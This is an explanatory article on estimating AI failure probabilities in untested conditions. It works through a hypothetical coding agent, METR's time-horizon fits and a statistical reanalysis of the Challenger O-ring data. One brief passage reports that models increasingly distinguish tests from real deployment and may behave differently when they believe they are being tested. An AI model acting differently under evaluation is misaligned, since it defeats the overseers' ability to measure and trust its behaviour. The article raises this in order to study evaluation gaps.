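# Estimating AI failure probabilities in conditions never tested

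## What it means to estimate a failure rate outside the tested range

Estimating a failure rate outside the tested range means using a system's record in tested conditions to judge how often it will fail in untested ones. Engineers have long faced this problem. It now arises with AI systems because developers test them on a limited set of tasks and then release them to people who use them for very different ones. Whoever approves the release needs a failure rate for a planned use that the test record does not cover.

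Part of the need to estimate failure rates comes from safety standards, many of which set their targets as rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects several. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, sets targets in failures per hour for equipment in constant use and in failures per use for equipment used rarely. Its strictest per-use level corresponds to roughly one failure in 10,000 uses. But according to the US military's MIL-STD-882E, which Lohn quotes, engineers can hardly assign a failure probability to a single software function, and past records give them no basis for doing so.

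### Terms and a running example

A hypothetical developer tests a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software for users, on 1,000 tasks written in English. Of these, 800 would each take a skilled programmer about five minutes, and the other 200 would each take about half an hour. In these tests, the agent works on a sealed copy of the code with no network connection, and it leaves the code broken on 4 of the five-minute tasks and 6 of the half-hour tasks. But customers will also give it five-hour jobs with live tool access, which lets it install packages, call outside services and change systems that other people are using.

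A failure probability is the chance that a system fails on one use drawn from stated conditions. For this agent, the estimate is 0.5% on five-minute tasks, 3% on half-hour tasks and 1% on the whole test set. Each estimate requires the exposure, which is the total number of uses, as well as the number of failures, because ten failures could come from 1,000 tasks or from 20.

A covariate is a measured condition that may change the failure probability, such as task length, language or tool access. There is reason to suspect these three because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and recover poorly from basic errors in longer workflows. The tested range is the set of covariate values, and combinations of values, that the test data contain. If the test data contain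 only long offline tasks and short live tasks, for example, long live tasks are outside the tested range.

The deployment distribution describes how often each kind of condition occurs in real use, and a distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution in the tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the inputs change while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. That relationship can also change. If a software package that the agent relies on is updated, the agent may fail more often on next month's half-hour tasks even though they look just like last month's, because a condition that nobody recorded has changed.

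### Scale, reweighting and extrapolation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak link between pre-deployment test results and real-world usefulness or risk. At least three shortfalls can cause such a gap, and they need different remedies.

The simplest change is in scale. Suppose customers send 100,000 tasks, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as in the test. The 1% estimate still applies, with some uncertainty due to chance in the test sample. Statisticians express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. Ten failures in 1,000 tasks give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

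A small test can miss a rare kind of failure. If the agent wipes a directory on one task in 20,000, then 1,000 tests have about a 5% chance of catching the failure, while 100,000 customer tasks have a better than 99% chance of producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day. Failures can therefore escape testing even without distribution shift. More tests of the same kind help here, since 60,000 would have a 95% chance of catching the failure.

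Reweighting becomes necessary when customers change the proportions. Say they send 30% five-minute tasks and 70% half-hour tasks. The developer can still work from the test record, as long as the failure probability within each kind of task stays put:

0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 3% = 2.25%

That is more than double the tested rate. The calculation weights each test result by its condition's share in deployment divided by its share in the tests, which is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for half-hour tasks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to adapt a method for deciding when to stop testing. Its guarantee requires the tester to know the ratio and keep it below a fixed bound. More tests in the old proportions would make the 0.5% and 3% estimates more precise but would not show which tasks customers send, so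 a developer who overlooked the change would become more confident in the 1% figure.

Estimating the overall failure rate requires extrapolation once use includes five-hour jobs with live tools. If these jobs make up a fifth of all use but none of the tests, the reweighting formula divides 0.2 by zero and is undefined. If *q* is the failure probability on these jobs, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2.25% + 0.2 × *q*, or 1.8% + 0.2*q*. Without any assumption about *q*, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 21.8%.

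*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) treats reweighting for a changed mix and extrapolating to a wholly absent condition as the two ends of one continuum. If the 1,000 tests included a single long job, the ratio would be finite, but that job would have a weight of 200, and whether it passed or failed would change the overall estimate by 20 percentage points.

The table shows what happens as the developer runs more tests in the original proportions, assuming that the observed rates stay the same. The last two columns do not account for sampling error.

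| Tests | Failures | 95% interval, original mix | Rate for the customers' mix of tested tasks | Overall rate with a fifth of use untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 2.25% | 1.8% to 21.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 2.25% | 1.8% to 21.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 2.25% | 1.8% to 21.8% |

The width of an interval also depends on what the evaluator is estimating. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because the benchmark is only a sample from it, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the population. Even the larger interval covers only similar questions and does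 not account for tasks unlike them, such as five-hour jobs.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the term "external validity" for whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances and workflows of actual use. The paper is mainly about AI that judges people, for example in hiring, but its argument about hidden quantities also applies to *q*. If two accounts agree on every observation but disagree about the quantity of interest, more observations of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement. Settling it requires a new kind of evidence or a defense of some assumption. When the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. If that range runs from 2% to 20%, a release that is acceptable at 2% but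 not at 20% would fail this test.

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and quotes a definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Under that definition, the 1,000 tests can support a safety case for short offline tasks, but the five-hour live jobs need a separate argument.

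### Priors and fitted curves

Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to add an assumption. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Suppose an engineer thinks the failure rate on five-minute tasks is either 1% or 5%, at even odds, and then sees one failure in 100 tests. That result is about twelve times as likely under the 1% rate, so the posterior puts 92% on 1% and 8% on 5%. If the engineer started with the same even odds for five-hour jobs, the tests change those odds only if the statistical model links short tasks to long ones. Without such a link, the posterior outside the tested range is the same as the prior.

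Logistic regression is a common choice of link. It works with the odds of failure, *p*/(1 − *p*), and assumes that their logarithm is a straight-line function of the covariate *x*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b* · *x*, or equivalently *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* · *x*))

Fitting the model usually means finding the *a* and *b* that make the observed results most probable. The resulting curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. It gives a probability for any *x*, however far from the data.

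The coding agent failed on 0.5% of five-minute tasks and 3% of thirty-minute tasks. If *x* is the logarithm of task length, the logistic curve through those two points reaches 24% at five hours. If *x* is the length in minutes, the curve exceeds 99.99% at five hours. Both curves match the test results exactly, so no number of extra tests at five and thirty minutes would tell them apart. This doubt about the form of the model, as distinct from the values of *a* and *b*, is called model uncertainty.

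The nonprofit evaluator METR has faced this problem in estimating the "time horizons" of AI agents. It fits a logistic curve to an agent's success against the logarithm of the time a skilled human would need for each task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, had the time horizon closest to the upper end of that range, where the data constrain the curve least. Reasonable alternative curves changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

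In one check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Removing the failures on easy tasks allowed the fitted curve to drop more steeply, which means a few failures on very short tasks had raised the estimate for very long ones. Even so, METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

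In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Six months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

The assumption of a straight line can be checked, at least within the range of the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Every test of the invented coding agent falls within that flat range. A real developer who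 fitted a slope to such tests could badly underestimate how difficult five-hour tasks would be for the agent.

### The Challenger case and its limits

The 1986 Challenger disaster is a historical case with few enough data to follow by hand. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch that January, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The 23 earlier flights with usable data had launched at 53°F to 81°F, a range of only 28 degrees, and the forecast for Challenger was 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest of them. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls going from those flights to the forecast temperature an "enormous extrapolation".

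But Challenger is almost too simple a model for AI testing. The analysis uses one covariate, temperature, and there was a physical reason to expect trouble at low temperatures, since cold rubber stiffens and seals less well. An evaluator of an AI system may have dozens of candidate covariates, and ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 combinations. Human intuition is also a poor guide to which direction is riskier. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels and actual difficulty for 22 language models.

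Task length also leaves much unexplained. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Something other than length separates those tasks, and a developer who has not identified it cannot be sure whether a new job lies inside the tested range. The developer also cannot rely on an overall measure of how unusual the job is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that no general rule relates distance from the test distribution to the size of the risk, which depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes.

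An agent can also create new conditions itself, for instance by installing a package that changes the system it is working on. Unlike an O-ring, it may also behave differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested, is therefore a covariate that may have one value throughout the tests and another in use.

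AI developers have a large advantage over the shuttle's engineers, who could not launch thirty shuttles at 31°F as a test. The coding agent's developer can build imitation tools and run 30 jobs of five hours each before any customer does. If the imitation tools behave like the live ones, six failures in those 30 jobs would give a 95% interval for *q* of about 8% to 39%, instead of 0 to 100%.

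## The Challenger record and the flights left off the chart

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA managers, and its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The participants later described the call to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which printed their testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*.

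Thiokol's main evidence was a flight from January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the primary seal in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also passed a seal on an October 1985 flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that the cold flight had let through much more gas, but he had no data to quantify his concern.

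George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Lund testified that the company had ended up trying to show that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

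In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Tufte (1997) examined the 13 charts that Thiokol had faxed to NASA for the call. The charts gave launch temperatures for only two of the shuttle's 24 previous flights.

### The full flight record

Each of the shuttle's two boosters had three field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, so every flight had six primary O-rings at risk. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists how many of the six had damage after each flight. Damage means erosion, excessive heating or "blow-by", the escape of hot gas past the ring. All of these flights returned safely.

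| Temperature | Flights | Damaged O-rings on each flight, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 | 2 |
| 57°F | 1 | 1 |
| 58°F | 1 | 1 |
| 63°F | 1 | 1 |
| 66°F | 1 | 0 |
| 67°F | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 68°F | 1 | 0 |
| 69°F | 1 | 0 |
| 70°F | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 72°F | 1 | 0 |
| 73°F | 1 | 0 |
| 75°F | 2 | 0, 2 |
| 76°F | 2 | 0, 0 |
| 78°F | 1 | 0 |
| 79°F | 1 | 0 |
| 81°F | 1 | 0 |

The table has 23 flights because the boosters from the fourth mission, which launched at 80°F in June 1982, were lost at sea. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists that flight's damage as unknown in *An Accident Rooted in History*, but still includes the flight when it counts three damaged flights out of 20 at 66°F or above, which in effect assumes that its O-rings were undamaged. Statistical papers usually drop the flight and count three out of 19.

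The temperatures are also inconsistent. According to Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002), the usual table gives O-ring temperatures for only two flights, those of January and October 1985, and air temperatures for the rest. The Commission labels the whole column as joint temperature. O-rings can be colder than the air because a booster that has stood outside through a cold spell warms up slowly. Thiokol calculated 53°F for the O-rings in January 1985, when the air was at 64°F, and 75°F in October 1985, when the air was at 78°F.

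Sources give different temperatures for the Challenger launch. Tufte gives the forecast as 26°F to 29°F. The Commission lists a joint temperature of 31°F, which statistical papers tend to use as the forecast. *O-ring Failure Rates Prior to the Challenger Shuttle Loss*, a teaching exercise from the astrophysics institute KIPAC, gives an air temperature of 36°F at launch. These discrepancies affect any curve drawn through the data, but they do not change which four earlier flights were the coldest. Even at 64°F, the January 1985 flight would be colder than the fifth-coldest, at 66°F.

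### From seven flights to 23

Seven flights had O-ring damage. Two O-rings were damaged at 53°F, one each at 57°F, 58°F and 63°F, one on each of two flights at 70°F, and two at 75°F. Plotted without the undamaged flights, these points form a shallow U, with the most damage at the lowest and highest temperatures, and show no clear trend. The Commission saw "nothing irregular" in this distribution.

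Adding the 16 flights without damage changes the pattern on the chart, because they all launched at 66°F or above. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones.

An exact test shows how surprising that split would be if temperature made no difference. In that case, any seven of the 23 flights would be equally likely to be the damaged ones, which gives C(23,7) = 245,157 possible sets. C(19,3) = 969 of these sets include all four of the coldest flights, with the other three drawn from the remaining 19.

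C(19,3) / C(23,7) = 969 / 245,157 ≈ 0.4%

That is about one chance in 250, but it somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line between 63°F and 66°F was chosen after seeing the data. A rank test, which uses the order of all the temperatures and needs no dividing line, gives about a 2% chance of damage falling this heavily on the colder flights. The University of Wisconsin's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a post for a data visualization course, warns that even the full plot can lead people to find patterns in a small sample.

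The result also depends on what counts as damage. Tufte notes that the O-rings on the 63°F flight showed signs of heating but no damage. If that flight counts as undamaged, there are six damaged flights, and the chance that at least three of the four coldest flights would be among them is 4%.

Seven other flights had damage in the joints at the rocket nozzle but none in the field joints, and all of them launched at 67°F or above. Adding them would bring the total to 14 of 23 flights and raise the probability that the four coldest would all be included by chance to 11%. Leaving them out is reasonable because the nozzle joint had a different design with a safer backup seal, and the leak that destroyed Challenger was in a field joint. But an analyst who did not know how the joints worked could easily have pooled the two kinds and lost most of the evidence that temperature mattered.

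Another possible explanation is a change in how crews checked the seals before each flight. They pumped air between the two O-rings in a joint, and from February 1984 they routinely used 200 pounds per square inch on the field joints, up from 50 or 100 on most earlier flights. The Commission thought that the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so the higher pressure might have caused damage that looks like an effect of cold.

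In the Commission's table, six of the 15 flights from February 1984 onward had field-joint damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference among those 15, the chance that the six damaged flights would include the four coldest would be C(11,2)/C(15,6) = 55/5,005, or about 1.1%. The higher pressure may well have made damage more common, but it does not explain why the damage was concentrated among the colder flights.

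### Why incidents need a denominator

Looking only at cases in which something went wrong is called selection on incidents. Bayes' rule shows what it leaves out. If *D* is damage and *t* is a temperature band, the failure probability in that band is:

P(*D* | *t*) = P(*t* | *D*) · P(*D*) / P(*t*)

The seven damaged flights supply only P(*t* | *D*), the share of damaged flights in each band. The analyst also needs P(*D*), the share of all flights that had damage, and P(*t*), the share of all flights that launched in the band. Both require the exposure. With the full record, the calculation for the two bands is:

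Cold: (4/7 × 7/23) / (4/23) = 1, or 100%

Warm: (3/7 × 7/23) / (19/23) = 3/19, or about 16%

If 12 of the 16 undamaged flights had launched in cold weather and four in warm weather, the damage rate would have been 4 out of 16, or 25%, in the cold and 3 out of 7, or 43%, in the warm. Warm launches would have looked more dangerous, even though the plot of damaged flights would have been the same.

Comparing the two bands does not remove the problem. Dividing one rate by the other cancels P(*D*), but the exposure remains:

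P(*D* | cold) / P(*D* | warm) = [P(cold | *D*) / P(warm | *D*)] × [P(warm) / P(cold)] = 4/3 × 19/4 ≈ 6.3

The damaged flights alone give the first factor, 4/3, which makes cold look only slightly worse. Most of the difference comes from the second factor, because the shuttle had launched almost five times as often in warm weather as in cold.

The developer of the hypothetical coding agent could make the same mistake. Of the agent's ten failures, six were on half-hour tasks and four on five-minute tasks. If the developer looked only at the failures, they might conclude that half-hour tasks were one and a half times as likely to fail. But the tests included four times as many five-minute tasks, so half-hour tasks were six times as likely to fail. Databases of AI incidents have the same problem on a larger scale.

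### Truncated and censored records

How much an analyst can recover depends on what is missing. Data are truncated when the number of successes is unknown, and censored when the number is known but the conditions in which they occurred are not. An analyst who has only the seven damaged flights has truncated data. If the analyst learns that 16 other flights had no damage, but not how cold it was for each, the data become censored.

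Truncated data can give a failure rate only with an extra assumption, such as that every O-ring had the same chance of damage, independently of the others. The seven damaged flights had nine damaged O-rings in total, and a high chance of damage would have produced more flights with two or three. The best fit is about 10% per O-ring, which implies damage on 47% of flights and a total of about 15 flights. In fact, there were 23 flights, and 30% of them had damage. The assumption also rules out any effect of temperature, which is what the analyst wants to know about.

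KIPAC built its exercise around censored data. The model uses an S-shaped curve for the chance that a flight has any O-ring damage. Both ends of the curve can settle at any level, so the fitted curve can be flat if the data show no trend. The complete record gives an estimate of 83% at 36°F, with a 68% interval of 58% to 96%.

The exercise then leaves out the temperatures of the undamaged flights. In one version, the analyst still knows their range, and the estimate at 75°F is 18%, with an interval of 10% to 28%. In another, an undamaged flight could have launched at any temperature on the chart, and the estimate at 60°F is 32%, with an interval of 22% to 43%.

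These estimates are for different temperatures, so comparing them does not directly measure how much censoring worsens them. Still, 32% at 60°F is suspiciously close to the 30% damage rate for all flights, given that the nearest flights, at 58°F and 63°F, both had damage. Without the temperatures of the undamaged flights, the model's estimate apparently moved toward the average.

A little information about the successes can make up for much of this loss. An analyst who knows only that all 16 undamaged flights launched at 66°F or above can still work out that damage occurred on all four flights below 66°F and on three of the 19 others.

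### What the engineers knew

The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between damage and cold, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried one out. Tufte goes further and blames the accident on the failure to make that link. He argues that the Thiokol engineers had the right theory but left 92% of the flight temperatures off their charts. He writes that with the correct scatterplot or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

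Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the scatterplot because they had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and received none of it. Boisjoly is a co-author of the reply and had a reputation to defend. Wujek (1995), in *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis*, also reports that the flight-by-flight data were unavailable before the accident, but the source is again Boisjoly. The Commission assembled the temperatures within months, so the records evidently existed, even if they had not reached the people making the case against launch.

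Sources also disagree about which chart people saw that night. A 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, describes the plot of seven damaged flights as an important part of the discussion. Tufte says that two members of the Commission's staff drew it after the accident to illustrate the faulty reasoning. If Tufte is right, the discussion used even less of the record than the plot suggests.

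Robison and colleagues also think Tufte misread the engineers' argument. Tufte's scatterplot adds up several kinds of damage, but the engineers worried about blow-by, because a seal that does not close in time can let gas burn through the joint. At 53°F, the gas had left black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints. At 75°F, the marks were light gray and covered arcs of only 30 to 40 degrees.

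A bench test also suggested that O-rings sealed less well in the cold. Thiokol's Arnie Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. The O-ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are weak evidence of a trend, but the engineers' recommendation did not depend on a trend. The engineers argued that nobody should launch far outside the temperature range of past flights without evidence that it was safe, and the coldest of those flights had been at 53°F. This argument is sound whether it rests on two temperatures or 23. The managers rejected it that night because they wanted proof of danger, which the engineers did not have.

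Tufte's claim that the full scatterplot would have changed the managers' minds can't be tested, and the Wisconsin post argues that a poor decision process can override good analysis. The managers could also have answered that every flight with damaged O-rings had returned. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that the call had covered two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F. Those tests used a laboratory device instead of a real booster joint, but they would have given anyone who favored launching a reason to discount the plot.

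### How much four cold flights can show

The Commission wrote that O-ring damage became "almost a certainty" when the joint was colder than 65°F. It based that phrase on four flights, all of which had damage. If the true chance of damage were only 50%, all four would still have damage about 6% of the time. The exact 95% interval for four out of four is 40% to 100%. Three of the 19 warmer flights had damage, which gives an interval of about 3% to 40%. Cold launches probably were more prone to damage, but these counts do not show that damage was nearly inevitable.

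A Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. If an analyst initially treats every damage rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for flights below 65°F, then after four damaged flights out of four, the probability that the rate is above 95% is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An analyst who already knew that cold rubber seals poorly could reasonably expect a higher rate from the start, but part of the confidence would then come from the physics.

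The Commission's count also excludes ground tests. Its table lists eight test motors that fired at temperatures between 40°F and 61°F, none with field-joint damage. Including them would change the cold record from damage in four out of four cases to damage in four out of 12. Tufte gives such tests almost no weight because the motors lay on fixed horizontal stands and never flew. Robison and colleagues consider them relevant because firing a motor on its side strains the joints for longer than a launch does.

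The test motors may have had an advantage unrelated to temperature. During the hearings, a commissioner suggested that technicians had smoothed the putty in the joints before test firings, and Mulloy replied that this was necessary because the motors were assembled horizontally. On the shuttle, gas reached the O-rings through holes in the putty. If the smoothing removed those holes, the eight clean firings are weak evidence of how the same joints would behave in flight.

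The four cold flights launched between 53°F and 63°F, but "less than 65" also covers Challenger's 31°F, a temperature at which no shuttle had launched before.

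## Statistical estimates of O-ring failure at 31°F

In 1989, three years after the accident, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated how likely a field joint was to fail catastrophically in a launch at 31°F. They wrote, in the introduction that Cherry reprints, that any proof that the launch was unsafe had to be a probability. They used only data that existed on the night of the teleconference, although the Thiokol engineers had few of the temperatures in it.

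Later statisticians have mostly agreed that the launch was too dangerous, but they disagree about how much 23 warmer flights could show about a launch at 31°F.

### Fitting a curve to the flights

The 23 flights supply 138 observations, one for each primary O-ring, and nine of those O-rings had damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley assumed that every O-ring on a flight at temperature *t* had the same chance *p* of damage, whatever happened to the other five. The number of damaged O-rings on a flight then follows the binomial distribution:

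P(*k* damaged) = C(6,*k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(6 − *k*)

For the effect of temperature, they used logistic regression. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* fits this model to the full record and gets:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = 5.085 − 0.1156 · *t*

The right-hand side is −1.04 at 53°F and 1.50 at 31°F, which gives:

53°F: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.04) ≈ 0.26

31°F: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−1.50) ≈ 0.82

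The curve predicts 1.6 damaged O-rings on a flight at 53°F, where two were actually damaged, and about five on a flight at 31°F. Each extra degree of warmth lowers the odds of damage by about 11%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 19%. Standard tests show no sign of a bad fit, but they compare the curve only with flights between 53°F and 81°F.

Even if the logistic curve is right, the estimate at 31°F is imprecise. The uncertainty in the two coefficients implies a 95% interval of about 9% to 56% at 53°F and 16% to 99% at 31°F. The estimate also depends on the launch temperature, which is disputed. The same curve gives 89% at 26°F, the bottom of Tufte's range for the forecast, and 72% at 36°F, the air temperature that KIPAC uses.

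The estimate also depends heavily on one warm flight in October 1985, when two O-rings were damaged at 75°F. The curve gives each O-ring a 2.7% chance of damage at that temperature, so two or more would be damaged on only about 1% of such flights. Excluding the October 1985 flight raises the estimate at 31°F from 82% to 96%.

Dropping a flight because it weakens the trend is bad practice, but this flight's O-ring problems were physically different. Its two affected O-rings had only blow-by, while the damaged O-rings on the other flights had erosion. An analyst predicting erosion can therefore keep the flight and count it as having no erosion.

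*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), fits a curve that gives each O-ring a 95% chance of erosion at 31°F, with a 90% interval of 50% to 100%. The fit also includes the pressure that crews used to check the seals, which was a rival explanation for the damage on the cold flights. Temperature has a clear effect in this fit, but pressure does not.

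### From erosion to catastrophe

Every flight with an eroded O-ring had returned safely, so a high chance of erosion did not necessarily mean a high chance of disaster. Each primary O-ring had a secondary one behind it. To cause a disaster, hot gas had to erode the primary, blow past it, erode the secondary and get past that.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley linked damage to catastrophe with a chain of conditional probabilities, in which each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The National Research Council published a similar chain for the same joints:

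| Step | Evidence | Probability at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| The primary O-ring erodes | Fitted curve | 0.95 |
| Gas blows past the eroded primary | 7 of 24 eroded O-rings | 0.292 |
| The secondary O-ring erodes | 2 of 7 such cases | 0.286 |
| The eroded secondary fails | No failures before Challenger | Unknown (*A*) |

Multiplying the four steps gives 0.079*A* for one joint. A failure in any of the six field joints could destroy the shuttle:

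P(at least one joint fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.079*A*)^6

As *A* goes from 0 to 1, this probability goes from 0 to 39%. The flight data could not narrow that range much because no secondary O-ring had failed. In July 1985, a Thiokol engineer said that if a field joint ever got that far, the outcome would be a "jump ball". Reading that as *A* = 0.5 gives a 22% chance of losing the shuttle.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited to launch until it was 60°F. Setting *A* to 0.29 in the Council's chain reproduces both figures. They differ only because the chance of erosion, the first step in the chain, falls from 95% at 31°F to 13% at 60°F.

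The later steps of the chain use the same probabilities at every temperature, which is a weakness. The Council found no significant effect of temperature on them, but it had only seven cases in which gas blew past an eroded primary. The 95% interval for two out of seven is 4% to 71%, so a large effect could have gone undetected. Thiokol's bench test had suggested that cold O-rings were slow to seal, and the secondary O-rings were made of the same rubber. If cold slowed them too, the 13% estimate is probably too low.

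Figures for 31°F can look contradictory when they are answers to different questions:

| Outcome | Estimate at 31°F |
|---|---|
| A given O-ring has erosion or blow-by | 82% |
| A given O-ring has erosion | 95% |
| At least one of the six O-rings has erosion or blow-by | Over 99.9% |
| A field joint fails catastrophically | At least 13% |

### Curves that separate below 53°F

In 1991, the statistician Michael Lavine objected that the estimate at 31°F depended on the choice of curve. Analysts commonly use three link functions to turn a straight-line score, *s* = *a* + *b* · *t*, into a probability:

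Logit: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

Probit: *p* = Φ(*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

Complementary log-log: *p* = 1 − exp(−e^*s*)

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted probit, logit and complementary log-log models to the erosion data. The curves almost coincide between 53°F and 81°F. At 31°F, the median estimate is 93% with the probit, 96% with the logit and nearly 100% with the complementary log-log.

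The data cannot distinguish the curves because no flight had damage to more than a third of its O-rings. When *p* is small, the logit and the complementary log-log are both close to e^*s*. If e^*s* is 0.05, for example, the logit gives 4.8% and the complementary log-log gives 4.9%. If e^*s* is 3, they give 75% and 95%. The flights constrain the curves only where the probability of damage is low, but the estimate for 31°F comes from where it is high. Detecting the small differences in shape between 53°F and 81°F would take far more than 23 flights.

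Lavine also tried a method that doesn't fit a curve. It assumes only that O-rings fail independently of one another and that a colder launch is never safer than a warmer one, an assumption called monotonicity.

If the failure probability never rises with temperature, the best fit at 53°F is the observed rate of two in six, or 0.33. It needs no adjustment because the next three temperatures, 57°F, 58°F and 63°F, each had a lower rate of one in six. There were no flights below 53°F, so the only constraint at 31°F is that the probability must be at least 0.33. Any value from 0.33 to 1 fits the record equally well.

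This result does not depend on distance from the data. The range would be the same at 52°F, one degree below the lowest tested temperature, as at 31°F, 22 degrees below it. An engineer who expects the failure rate at 52°F to be close to the rate at 53°F is adding an assumption about how quickly the rate can change with temperature.

The figure of 0.33 is also not a firm lower limit. It comes from six O-rings on one flight, and the 95% interval for two out of six is 4% to 78%. The estimate again depends on the outcome chosen. All four of the coldest flights had at least one damaged O-ring, so the best-fitting probability of any damage on a flight at 31°F is exactly 1. This is compatible with a probability of 0.33 per O-ring, because if each O-ring has a one-in-three chance of damage, at least one of six will be damaged 91% of the time.

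The assumption that O-ring damage becomes more likely as temperature falls came from what engineers knew about cold rubber. The flight data support it only loosely, because the damage at 70°F and 75°F goes against the trend. Without the engineers' knowledge of rubber, an analyst would have no basis for ruling out a low failure rate at 31°F.

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published Lavine's paper, *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991), with a comment by Dalal and Hoadley. Dalal and Hoadley's original paper had already compared several models before settling on the logistic curve, and Draper calls that comparison thorough. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether the final interval should account for uncertainty about the choice of curve.

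Lavine's objection does little to justify the launch. Even if the chance of erosion was only 0.33, the chain in the previous section, with *A* at 0.29, gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe, more than double the figure for 60°F.

### Averaging over six models

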